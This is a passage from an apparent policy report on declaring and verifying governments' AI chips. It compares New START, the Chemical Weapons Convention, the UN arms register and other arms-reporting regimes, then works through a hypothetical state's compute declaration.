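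Missiles have few uses outside war, although both countries have used some to launch satellites. New START kept even those launch sites in its database. Bombers are a closer parallel to chips, since the same aircraft can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. The treaty exempted conventional versions only if they had differences that satellites or inspectors could see, and it generally kept the two kinds at separate bases. This exemption does not work for chips, because an engineer can switch a cluster from weather models to military ones without changing anything visible. START's simpler rule of counting an object whatever it carries works for chips because it does not depend on how they are used.

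Satellites can see silos, submarines and bombers, and they can see large data centers with their cooling equipment and power lines. But they can't count the chips inside, just as they can't count the warheads inside a missile. For warheads, the superpowers relied on declarations backed by inspections, and American confidence fell when the inspections stopped. Chips are harder to estimate than warheads. A missile has room for only a few warheads, which limits how wrong an outsider can be, while a large building might hold anything from a few thousand chips to several hundred thousand, and its power supply gives only a rough idea of the number.

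New START also prohibited both countries from basing the missiles, launchers and bombers it covered outside their own territory, though bombers could make temporary visits abroad. This prevented disputes over who had to declare weapons based in another country. A similar dispute could arise under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example over who declares an American computing cluster on a base in Germany. A ban on computing abroad would be very hard to negotiate, because governments and their contractors rent computing across borders. Requiring both owners and users to declare it, as Baker and colleagues propose, would be more realistic.

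| START device | Use for state-owned chips |
|---|---|
| Unique identifiers | Carry over well, because manufacturers already number their products; copied or altered numbers are a risk |
| Notice of changes | Carries over for servers and clusters, but not for every chip |
| Notice before a missile leaves the factory | Could work, but most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the notice would have to come from a third party |
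| Exhibitions of new types | Could help the parties agree how many H100-equivalents a new chip represents |
| Confidential details with public totals | Carries over, most easily between two states |
| Freedom to disperse declared weapons | Does not carry over to fixed data centers |
| Equal inspection quotas and equal exchanges of test data | Depend on rough parity |

START's combination of confidential details and public totals may be its most useful feature for agreements on military computing. The Soviet Union could give the United States site coordinates without publishing them, while outsiders could still follow progress toward the limits. But at first only two governments were supposed to hold the confidential details, so a leak would have had few possible sources. In a multilateral AI agreement, dozens of states might receive the list. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this by sending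 registers automatically only to the United States and China.

Rough parity made several other parts of New START acceptable. In 2011 the United States had 17% more deployed warheads than Russia, close enough that equal ceilings did not leave either side permanently behind. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged telemetry on an equal number of test flights, up to five a year. If holdings were very unequal, the same quota would cover a much larger share of the smaller side's sites. For example, if one state had 100 military computing sites and its rival had ten, 18 inspections a year could reach all of the rival's sites but fewer than a fifth of the larger state's.

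The Soviet Union gave up more secrecy under START I than the United States, whose coordinates were already unclassified, but it received limits on American missiles in return. China might also have to reveal more than the United States in a register that listed sites, because so much about American data centers is already public. A register without limits would give China nothing comparable in return, and the United States could put little pressure on China by threatening to withhold data that China could find elsewhere.

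## How the Chemical Weapons Convention makes states declare stocks and sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same declaration rules to all 193 member states, most of which never had chemical weapons. The START treaties, by contrast, bound two governments with forces of similar size. The Convention bans chemical weapons completely, has no national-security exclusion, and forbids reservations to its articles, so a government can't join but exempt its army. Members send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has inspectors on its permanent staff.

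### Declaring weapons

OPCW's *Article III* requires a state to declare any chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, or that are anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, within 30 days after the convention takes effect for that state. A separate clause requires it to report weapons on its territory that another state owns and keeps in a place under that other state's control. Under similar rules for chips, the United States would declare a cluster it owned at a base in Germany, and Germany would report that the cluster was there.

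OPCW's *A. Declarations*, from the convention's annex on verification, requires states to declare the total quantity of each chemical and the name, coordinates and site diagram of every storage facility, with its boundary and bunkers marked. They must also provide an inventory for each facility, including empty munitions. The declaration is facility-level with national totals, but it isn't serialized, because states count shells by type and don't number them individually.

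States must also declare every plant that has made chemical weapons since January 1, 1946, with its products, capacity and equipment. They must declare any weapons they have sent to or received from other countries since that date, so a state can hide an import only if its supplier also leaves it out. A register of chips could include the same rule on transfers, because most advanced chips cross a border before anyone uses them. The convention lets states leave out weapons they buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

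After a state declares its weapons, it must let inspectors check them and may move them only to a destruction site.

### Declaring industry

Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, and Article VI requires a second set of declarations for chemicals that states may lawfully make and keep. The convention sorts the most relevant ones into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how little civilian use they have. The table gives the yearly quantities at which the duties start. The inspection numbers come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

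| Chemicals | Declaration | Routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as nerve agents and mustard gas | From 100 grams in research, medical and pharmaceutical laboratories; any amount for military protection | All declared facilities | 11 |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | Above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above ten times the declaration threshold | 49 |
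| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes | 130 |

For Schedules 2 and 3, states submit national totals and lists of plants, and update them every year. Separate thresholds for declaration and inspection keep the inspectors' workload manageable. Schedule 2's inspection threshold is ten times its declaration threshold. If the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues used the same ratio, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would be registered, but routine inspections would start only above 160.

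Inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. States had declared 5,382 industrial sites by about 2013, and if the number is still similar, inspectors reach fewer than 4% of them a year. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, the convention limits a country's annual inspections to three plus 5% of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A state with 100 sites would receive at most eight inspections and a state with ten sites at most three. The smaller state could still have a larger share of its sites inspected, but the difference is less than if both states received the 18 inspections allowed under New START.

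Which of the two kinds of declaration applies depends on what the chemicals are for, not who owns them. A defense ministry may make a little nerve agent to test gas masks, and it declares this work under Article VI, as industry does. Medical laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year are exempt from declaring, but military laboratories doing protective work are not. Existing AI agreements, by contrast, exempt military users.

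### What states declared and destroyed

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Russia and the United States held more than 90% of it. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities. They destroyed 74 of these and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses. The United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last declared one in the world, at a plant in Kentucky on July 7, 2023, Chemistry World reported.

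No other agreement has made so many governments disclose a whole class of weapons and then destroy it. But the destruction completed in 2023 covered only the stockpiles that states had declared as their own. Japan is still destroying weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, and the OPCW's Director-General told members not to say that the period of destruction had ended. Syria also turned out to have weapons it had never declared.

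### Keeping declarations confidential

START's confidential details initially went to only two governments, but the Chemical Weapons Convention had to protect military information in an organization open to every country. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers "both civil and military activities" and allows the organization to require only the minimum information it needs. The state that supplies information can mark how sensitive it is. Other members may receive the declarations they need to judge compliance, but the public has no right to them.

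One of the eight possessor states used these rules to keep its name out of official reports, which named Albania, India and others but listed this state only as "A State Party". Outsiders widely believe that it was South Korea. The arrangement spared the government from publicly admitting that it had chemical weapons, but it didn't stop outsiders from working out who it was. A confidential register of chips might similarly let an intelligence agency avoid official confirmation of a site, but the agency could not count on the site staying secret.

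Spying is another risk. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network. The OPCW said it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between October 2025 and March 2026, and warned that an advanced attack could reach confidential information. Spies would probably try even harder to get a list of the world's military data centers than files about chemical plants.

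### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors confirmed that all 27 production facilities Syria eventually declared had been destroyed.

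The inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to compare it with samples, documents and interviews. Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times over the following years, adding, for instance, a plant that made the poison ricin. The team recorded 26 issues with the declaration, only seven of which had been settled by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

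Pressure from other members achieved little. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare, among other things, where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights, including its right to vote. Inspectors had unusually broad powers in Syria, since a 2013 decision let them visit any site that a member named as part of the program. Even so, they could not find most of what was missing from the declaration, although they could tell it was wrong.

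Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in, handed over records and helped them interview experts from the old program. The OPCW now had information that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared might have been involved in the program. It started visiting them in March 2025.

Syria's government was cooperative but still had trouble controlling what was on its own bases. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors could not visit until the area was safe, and the OPCW advised the government to secure the cylinders in the meantime. When inspectors arrived on January 27, 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had removed them on December 24 and that a local scrapyard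 had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and the government opened an investigation.

The biggest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in central and northern Syria. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) reports that inspectors also found the type of bomb used against the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. At the UN Security Council, Britain called the find further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

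On July 9 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Eyon 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). Weeks earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had not completed any of the measures the council had demanded in 2020. The council seems to have rewarded cooperation before the declaration was complete. We think this was sensible, because a government that expects punishment for every old weapon it reports has less reason to keep looking for others.

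Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and inspectors verified their destruction in August (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). By October the government had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). The search continues, and in early November inspectors found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

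Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya also left munitions out of its 2004 declaration of chemical weapons, and the new authorities declared them after it fell in 2011. In both countries, the hidden weapons were discovered because the government that hid them was gone. Governments that stayed in power may have hidden weapons too, and others might not know.

Syria's late corrections are a discouraging precedent for a register of military chips. They were worth having because a bomb can still be dangerous, and an archive still useful, after 12 years. Information about chips loses its value much sooner. If a government hid a cluster and its successor admitted it a decade later, the admission would come too late to be of much use to the other parties to the agreement.

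### The inspection that no state has requested

The convention's strongest tool against omissions from declarations is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory or under that member's control, including a military base, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues instead requires its own council's consensus for an inspection.

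As of late 2026, no state was publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, though members have had occasions to do so. In March 2026 the OPCW called allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan a serious concern, but the states involved had only discussed them under the council's supervision. The OPCW has no authority to act in such a case on its own initiative. Ukraine invited experts to examine samples from its own battlefields, which is much easier than demanding entry to a Russian base.

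A state that requests a challenge inspection takes several risks. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has cleaned up, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, and may demand an inspection in return. A government that is already sure of its evidence can also publish it or impose sanctions without waiting for an inspection. These reasons not to request one would apply at least as strongly to a secret data center, so an AI agreement should not rely on challenge inspections as its main way to find hidden clusters. The right to demand one may still deter some cheating, but it is hard to say how much because the right has gone untested for nearly 30 years.

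A challenge inspection is also fairly slow. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site, for a total of five days. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, though, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Chemicals can leave traces for years. At the base near Aleppo, inspectors found 14 large storage containers empty but could still take samples from them. Technicians, however, could move many servers in five days and leave little evidence of how many chips had been there.

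The convention's rules on managed access would need even more changes. A host may remove papers, cover equipment, restrict what inspectors test for in samples, and ask them to inspect only some buildings of their choosing. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. (A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds.) The rules expressly allow the host to cover computers and log off from them because they have little to do with chemistry, but inspectors would visit a data center to see the computers. Negotiators could let the host turn off screens and hide data and network connections, as long as inspectors could still open the racks, count the chips and read their serial numbers.

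### Weapons to destroy and chips to keep

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to destroy the weapons they declare, so a government that wanted to keep some had to hide them, as Assad's did. Under a register that set no limits on computing, a government could keep using the chips it declared, and its main reason to hide a cluster would be to keep secret where it is and what it does. We therefore expect declarations to be more honest under such a register, at least from armed forces whose sites are already fairly well known. If the agreement later capped computing power or banned large training runs, hidden chips would become much more valuable, and a government that expected a cap might leave some out from the beginning.

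Declaring AI chips would expose a military for longer than declaring chemical weapons did. An enemy gains little from knowing the location of a nerve-gas depot once it is empty, but a data center remains a target for as long as it runs. Many generals in the states that gave up chemical weapons also no longer wanted them, whereas no major military sees AI computing that way. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, 12 years before the convention took effect.

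Violations would also be easier to excuse. AI chips are legal as long as they are registered, so a government caught with an undeclared cluster could blame a clerical error and amend its declaration, an excuse that would not work for a hidden sarin bomb. Syria did this for years with its chemical weapons declaration. An AI agreement still has to allow corrections, because large governments will accidentally omit some of their clusters. It could require each amendment to state whether the government or someone else found the error, so that other parties could tell a careful state from one that admits only what others have already discovered.

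The industry declarations are a closer model in most respects. They cover chemicals and plants with both peaceful and military uses, states make them every year, and the owners keep what they declare. The convention also gives states a commercial reason to join, since members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. Chip-producing countries could similarly sell only to states that submit a register. The model's weakness is that most of the declared plants belong to companies, whereas a government would have to open its own compute to inspectors.

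The nearest equivalent to a declared military cluster may therefore be the defense laboratory that makes nerve agent to test gas masks. It continues to do lawful military work, but its government must declare its location and admit inspectors. Armed forces accepted this for small amounts, though. A country may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for permitted purposes such as protection, whereas armies want a great deal of computing power and will use some of it to plan attacks. We think a register of chips should use thresholds and yearly updates like those in the convention's industry rules and, like Article III, cover everything a state owns or controls. The convention's history is good evidence that states would accept such rules for industry, but much weaker evidence that armed forces would accept them for computers they intend to keep.

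## What voluntary and regional arms reporting achieved

Governments also tell one another about their conventional military forces, mostly without a treaty that obliges them to. Like AI chips and unlike nerve gas, tanks and aircraft are things that armed forces intend to keep and buy more of. How states have reported such equipment is therefore fairly good evidence of how they would respond if asked to report military computing voluntarily.

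### The UN Register and its seven categories

The UN General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991 by 150 votes to none. Iraq had legally imported much of the weaponry it used to invade Kuwait, and governments wanted earlier warning of the next such build-up. Each year the UN asks its members how many major weapons they exported and imported the year before. The seven categories are battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, large-caliber artillery, combat aircraft (including armed drones), attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. States can also report small arms.

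The categories have size thresholds, much as a covered cluster would. A tank counts if it weighs at least 16.5 tons and has a gun of at least 75 millimeters, according to *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024). Naming the model is optional, so a state that imports ten tanks of one model and 15 of another from the same country need only report 25 tanks, even if one model is obsolete and the other is new. A bare count of chips would likewise fail to distinguish old chips from new ones.

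The UN asks states to report transfers to the Register, meaning weapons that crossed a border, and treats holdings, meaning the weapons a country's armed forces have, as background information. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the latest request from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, still invites only states "in a position to do so" to report holdings and purchases from their own factories. Of the 69 states that reported in 2024, only 15 included holdings and five included such purchases, according to UNODA.

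### Why holdings stayed optional

Wezeman (2003) explains in *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* that the 1991 resolution was a compromise. Governments had considered a political commitment and even a legally binding regime, but voluntary reporting was the fastest way to start, and many expected to fill the gaps within a few years. They chose to cover major weapons partly because open sources already tracked them, so official figures would reveal little new information.

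It was also easier to ask governments to report transfers than to report their own arsenals. Two governments know about every sale, and the seller may report it regardless of what the buyer prefers. But a government alone has the full figures for its arsenal, so no partner's report could embarrass it.

The gaps remained, although every group of experts that has reviewed the Register since 1994 considered giving national production a higher status, according to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The only change any group recommended was a reference form, in 2022, for states that choose to report national production. The groups work by consensus, so a few reluctant governments can block changes.

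Countries that import their weapons reveal more through the Register than countries that make their own. India reported every year in the Register's first decade, but Wezeman notes that the totals it reported were small because it built most of its own weapons. A register of chip imports would have the same bias, since it would miss the chips Huawei makes for Chinese customers.

Taiwan would be a further problem. The Register covers only transfers between UN members, and Taiwan is not one. China stopped reporting for almost a decade from 1998 because the United States had listed arms sales to Taiwan in its own report. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. If negotiators copied the Register's rule, they would leave out most of the trade they wanted to see. Without the rule, China might stop reporting again.

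### Who reports and who stops

Participation peaked in the early 2000s, fell by about two-thirds and has since partly recovered. The figures for the peak come from UNIDIR, those for 2021 to 2023 from *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* (Wezeman and Wezeman), those for 2024 from UNODA, and those for the last two years from the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat.

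| Year of the request | States reporting to the Register |
|---|---|
| Early 2000s | More than 120 at the peak |
| 2021 | 41, the lowest ever |
| 2022 | 56 |
| 2023 | 70 |
| 2024 | 69 |
| 2025 | 76, including late reports |
| 2026 | 72 by August 23 |

Each year's count can rise later because many states file late. ATT Secretariat's *Status of Reporting* (2026) appears to put the 2025 figure at 75 in March 2026, and ATT Secretariat (2026) appears to put it at 76 by August. The 2021 low also came during the pandemic, but even the best recent year is far below the peak.

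Much of the decline seems to have administrative causes. Officials in South East Asia told Wezeman and colleagues that they usually receive the request in February and that several agencies must agree on the figures by the May 31 deadline. Staff move on, and their successors need training. The United States did not report in 2022 because of staffing problems, then filed two years' reports in 2023. Secrecy does not explain cases like these, and a compute return would face the same problems.

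Another cause of the recovery is that members of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, who must report their arms transfers each year, can now have the same report forwarded to the Register. UNODA attributes part of the rise to this arrangement. By August 2026, states had given permission to forward 41 of the 70 treaty reports on 2025 transfers, so many of the Register's reports may be copies of reports that states already had to write.

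Other states have withheld reports more deliberately. Saudi Arabia has never reported, Egypt has reported once and Qatar three times, according to Wezeman and Wezeman. All three were among the ten largest arms importers in 2018–22. Pakistan reported 22 times, then stopped after its report for 2015. Russia, then the world's second-largest arms exporter, did not report for 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. It had missed only one year before.

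The Register covers more of the arms trade than the number of reporting states suggests, because most large exporters report. UNODA estimates that it captures about 90% of the trade by volume. Computing is even more concentrated, so a handful of reports could cover most of it. But if the United States alone refused to report, the reports would miss most of the world's AI compute, since it has about 72% of the total.

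### Whether the reports contained anything new

When Wezeman reviewed the Register's first decade, most of its data was already public, often in greater detail. Exceptions included Chinese and East European exports and Angola's imports. Official figures also have a diplomatic use, because a government can't easily deny a number it has supplied. But Wezeman concluded that the Register had achieved few of its practical goals, and that its data made it difficult to identify an arms build-up, let alone prevent one.

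Official figures are sometimes less complete than other public sources. The US report for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but Wezeman and Wezeman found at least 17 more in other public sources, 12 of them for Qatar. The United States had little reason to hide these deliveries, so the omission was probably a clerical error or a difference in definitions. Outsiders could catch it only because combat aircraft are hard to hide. Nobody could check a defense ministry's chips against press reports and photographs in the same way.

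Outsiders know so little about military chips, compared with arms, that even a rough official total would tell them something new. For the same reason, a government would give up more by reporting its chips than by reporting its arms. The Register got its best participation on the subject where governments gave up least by reporting.

### Military budgets and the one-figure form

Since 1980, the UN has asked its members to report their military spending. Participation peaked at 81 states for 2001, and 57 states reported in 2024. In 2023, four of the world's five largest spenders did not report, according to Wezeman and Wezeman. The United States had last reported its spending for 2015, China had not reported since 2021, Russia had not reported since 2020, and Saudi Arabia had never reported.

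The American case is odd because Congress publishes the defense budget in great detail. A state may see no benefit in filing a report when nobody will criticize it for not filing. Even relatively open governments might therefore not keep up voluntary reports on their AI computing.

The UN has tried to make it easier for states to report their military spending. UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) lets them submit a standardized form, a simplified form, a single figure, or, if they have no military spending, a "nil" report. A group of experts had recommended the single-figure option in 2017, but only four states used it in 2024, while 49 gave a breakdown by service and function. Most states that were willing to report were also willing to give detail, and asking for less did not persuade secretive states to report. A compute declaration that asks only for a total might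 also fail to persuade them.

### The Vienna Document

European reporting goes much further. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Canada, Russia and the Central Asian republics, exchange military information every year under the Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. It is politically binding, meaning that states have promised to follow it without signing a treaty. Each state reports its land and air forces in the European and Central Asian zone, down to brigades and regiments, with their personnel, major weapons and normal peacetime locations. Other states can check this information through a limited number of inspections and visits.

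In 2023, 51 of the 57 OSCE states took part in the exchange on military forces. The same states also exchange reports on their military budgets, which 46 submitted for 2022, and on their arms transfers, which 36 submitted. Wezeman and Wezeman note that the OSCE publishes the transfer reports but keeps those on forces and budgets confidential. States therefore reported the most sensitive information most often. Confidentiality probably helped, as did the firmer commitment behind the exchanges on forces and budgets, which the Vienna Document requires. Some states may also have had no transfers to report and submitted nothing. For military computing, the comparison favors a confidential exchange within a limited group over a public register open to everyone.

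Russia declined to take part in the Vienna Document's 2023 data exchange, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, even though the data was kept confidential. The document had already failed at its main task. In February 2022, Ukraine used its procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia about the troops gathering near the border, and Russia did not explain them. The yearly data did not help, because it listed where units were normally based and the invasion force had left its bases. Governments followed the build-up with satellites instead.

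### A binding treaty with data by unit

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) shows how much more states will disclose when they get something in return. Sixteen NATO members and six members of the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Every year each state listed its weapons in these categories by unit and location, and inspectors could visit to count them. The parties destroyed or converted more than 70,000 weapons.

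Between the yearly exchanges, a state had to notify the others when a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10% or more. This rule would suit computing better than START's notice for every missile. If a notice had been due each time capacity rose 10% above the last reported figure, Huawei's data center at Horinger would have required seven as it grew from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents in the summer of 2026, compared with tens of thousands if every chip had required one.

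The treaty's first dispute was over relabeling. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. It then said that three army divisions now belonged to the navy's coastal defense forces and that their equipment did not count. Western governments noticed because the Soviet figures were lower than their own estimates, and they held up ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count the weapons. If a government relabeled chips, other states would find it much harder to notice, since they have no independent count to compare with the declaration.

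Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped supplying data and accepting inspections. It objected to NATO's enlargement and to the Western refusal to ratify an updated version of the treaty while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. The NATO members kept sending Russia their own data until November 2011, hoping it would resume participation. Russia withdrew from the treaty on November 7, 2023, and the NATO members suspended it in response.

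The legal duty therefore produced detail, inspections and about 15 years of regular exchange, but it did not stop a major power, Russia, from suspending its participation for reasons unrelated to the data. It did change how other states learned of the decision, because Russia had to announce the suspension and give reasons. A state that drops out of a voluntary register doesn't send the form, and it can take a year or two before anyone is sure that the report isn't merely late.

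### China's missing plutonium figures

Yearly statements on civil plutonium are the closest example of states voluntarily declaring their total stock of a sensitive dual-use material. Nine states, including the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Japan, agreed on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1998. Each state publishes how much separated plutonium it has in civilian use, with larger stocks rounded to the nearest 100 kilograms. Rounding can therefore leave out up to 50 kilograms, which could be enough for six bombs under the agency's assumption of about 8 kilograms each. The statements exclude plutonium in military programs unless a government has declared that its forces no longer need it.

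Even a national total can be incomplete. Japan's figures for 2011 and 2012 omitted 640 kilograms of plutonium in fresh fuel because operators had loaded the fuel into a reactor that was shut down. Japanese officials said that fuel inside a reactor did not have to be included. A government could make the same argument about chips that a ministry had bought but not yet switched on.

China's last statement reported about 41 kilograms of civilian plutonium at the end of 2016. It then stopped reporting, without a clear public explanation, while it was building fast reactors and reprocessing plants that could use and produce far more. Britain continued to publish with roughly 140 tonnes, so the size of a stock evidently did not decide who reported. We suspect that China found a small, stable figure easier to publish than a growing one, especially when American analysts were asking whether the new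 plants could supply weapons. Military computing is growing everywhere, so every government that reported it would have to decide from the first year whether to keep publishing a growing figure.

By contrast, yearly reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention rose from 17 reports in 1987 to a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Championing disarmament* (2025). But the states filing these reports have renounced biological weapons, so their reports are not supposed to reveal any military strength.

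### A voluntary compute return and its likely filers

A voluntary return on government computing could fit on one page. It would give the national total of state compute in H100-equivalents on a fixed date, the conversion formula, and the number of covered clusters. Separate lines would cover chips that are delivered but not running, capacity that contractors reserve for the government, and capacity abroad. The total could include intelligence agencies' compute without listing it separately. Governments without any covered clusters would file a nil report, which takes little effort and distinguishes them from governments that did not report.

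If the purpose were only reassurance, states could round their figures, as they do for plutonium. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 H100-equivalents could hide up to 500. According to the figures in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, that much computing would reach the treaty's limit on training runs in just over three weeks, so the rounded declaration would be too coarse to serve as a baseline for that limit.

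If states treated compute as they treat military holdings, perhaps 15 would report it publicly. Most would be European, probably with a few other close American allies, and together they would have little of the world's military computing. Attaching the compute declaration to a report that states already have to write might bring in some more states. Many nil reports would make participation look better than it was.

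The United States might file returns for its civilian agencies and nuclear laboratories, where much of the information is already public, but its record of reporting military spending suggests that it could stop with little notice from others. We expect China to report a civilian total at most, and to stop reporting it if the figure became awkward. Russia has left nearly every exchange described here. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, whose governments are spending heavily on AI, have hardly ever filed an arms report. A confidential exchange between the United States and China would be more useful than all the other returns combined, but each would want to see the other's figure first, and neither could insist on this under a voluntary system.

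## National totals, lists of sites, or serial numbers

At a minimum, a state can declare the national total of its AI chips. It can also list the sites that hold them, or every chip by serial number. The superpowers' arms treaties became more detailed in this way over three decades. SALT II used national totals, START I added lists of bases, and New START added identifiers on every missile.

The example of an invented state, Tavia, can show the drawbacks of each step and what it allows. Tavia's government uses 250,000 H100-equivalents at ten sites, three of them classified. It has 80,000 H100s, 60,000 new chips that are each 2.5 times as fast, and 40,000 older chips that are each half as fast as an H100.

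| Site | Main user | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National research center | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | Nuclear laboratory | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | Public language-model project | 21,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | Health institute | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 | Weather service | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| 6 | Social-security agency | 17,000 | 9,000 |
| 7 | Military logistics office | 14,000 | 9,000 |
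| 8 | Army planning center (classified) | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| 9 | Signals-intelligence agency (classified) | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | Air force, in a leased commercial hall (classified) | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 180,000 | 250,000 |

Tavia's aggregate declaration would have one line, giving its total as 250,000 H100-equivalents on January 1. Its facility-level declaration would have ten lines, each with coordinates, a number of chips and a capacity, but Tavia would not have to disclose who uses each site. Its serialized declaration would have 180,000 lines, each with a chip's serial number, model, server and site. If Tavia listed eight-chip servers instead of individual chips, it would need 22,500 lines.

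### The total

Even from a single-line declaration, a rival can estimate the computing at Tavia's three classified sites by subtracting the open sites from the national total. If outside analysts put the seven open sites at 175,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining 75,000 must be at the classified sites. Even if the analysts' estimate is off by 10%, the rival learns that Tavia's secret computing is between roughly 57,000 and 93,000. The more a country publishes about its civilian machines, the more its total reveals about the rest.

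Inspectors, however, can do very little with a total. Suppose Tavia declares 250,000 H100-equivalents but has 300,000. Inspectors visit one building and count 40,000, which is consistent with the declaration because the other 210,000 could be elsewhere. They visit another and count 60,000, which is also consistent. No single chip can contradict the declaration, because it doesn't list particular chips or buildings. To prove it false, inspectors would have to find more than 250,000 H100-equivalents in all and show that they had counted none twice.

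Arms controllers had the same difficulty with missiles and tanks. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, note that a complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit because a single sighting of a banned weapon proves a violation. They proposed tagging every permitted item. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, explain that this turns a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items, so one untagged tank proves cheating. They were considering a treaty covering more than 140,000 weapons across Europe, which is fewer items than Tavia has chips.

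A total is still somewhat useful because other governments can compare it with sales and customs records, and a large mismatch would give them a reason to ask questions. It also takes little work to produce, although an office in Tavia has to collect figures from agencies that may not normally share them.

### The list of sites

If a declaration lists ten sites instead of one national total, inspectors can check a single site. If it lists 16,000 chips at site 8, for example, they should find 2,000 servers with eight chips each, and they can count the servers and open a few. Satellite images can also help show whether the building looks big enough and has enough cooling for that many chips.

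The main way to cheat on such a list is to declare chips at a site and keep them somewhere else. A government might do this because sales records show that it bought the chips and it has to account for them. If Tavia moved 5,000 chips from site 8 to a secret building, it would have to fill the gap before inspectors arrived, perhaps with chips from site 2. Without serial numbers, inspectors who visited both sites a week apart could count the same chips twice. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting all ten sites on the same day, but that would take ten teams and much cooperation from the host.

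Tavia mainly gives away the location and size of its three classified sites. Leaving out the users' names would not protect these sites for long, since a rival could match the other seven of the ten lines to buildings it already knows. Updates reveal more. If site 9 tripled in a year while site 8 stayed the same, foreign analysts could infer that Tavia was investing in intercepting communications.

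### Serial numbers and random checks

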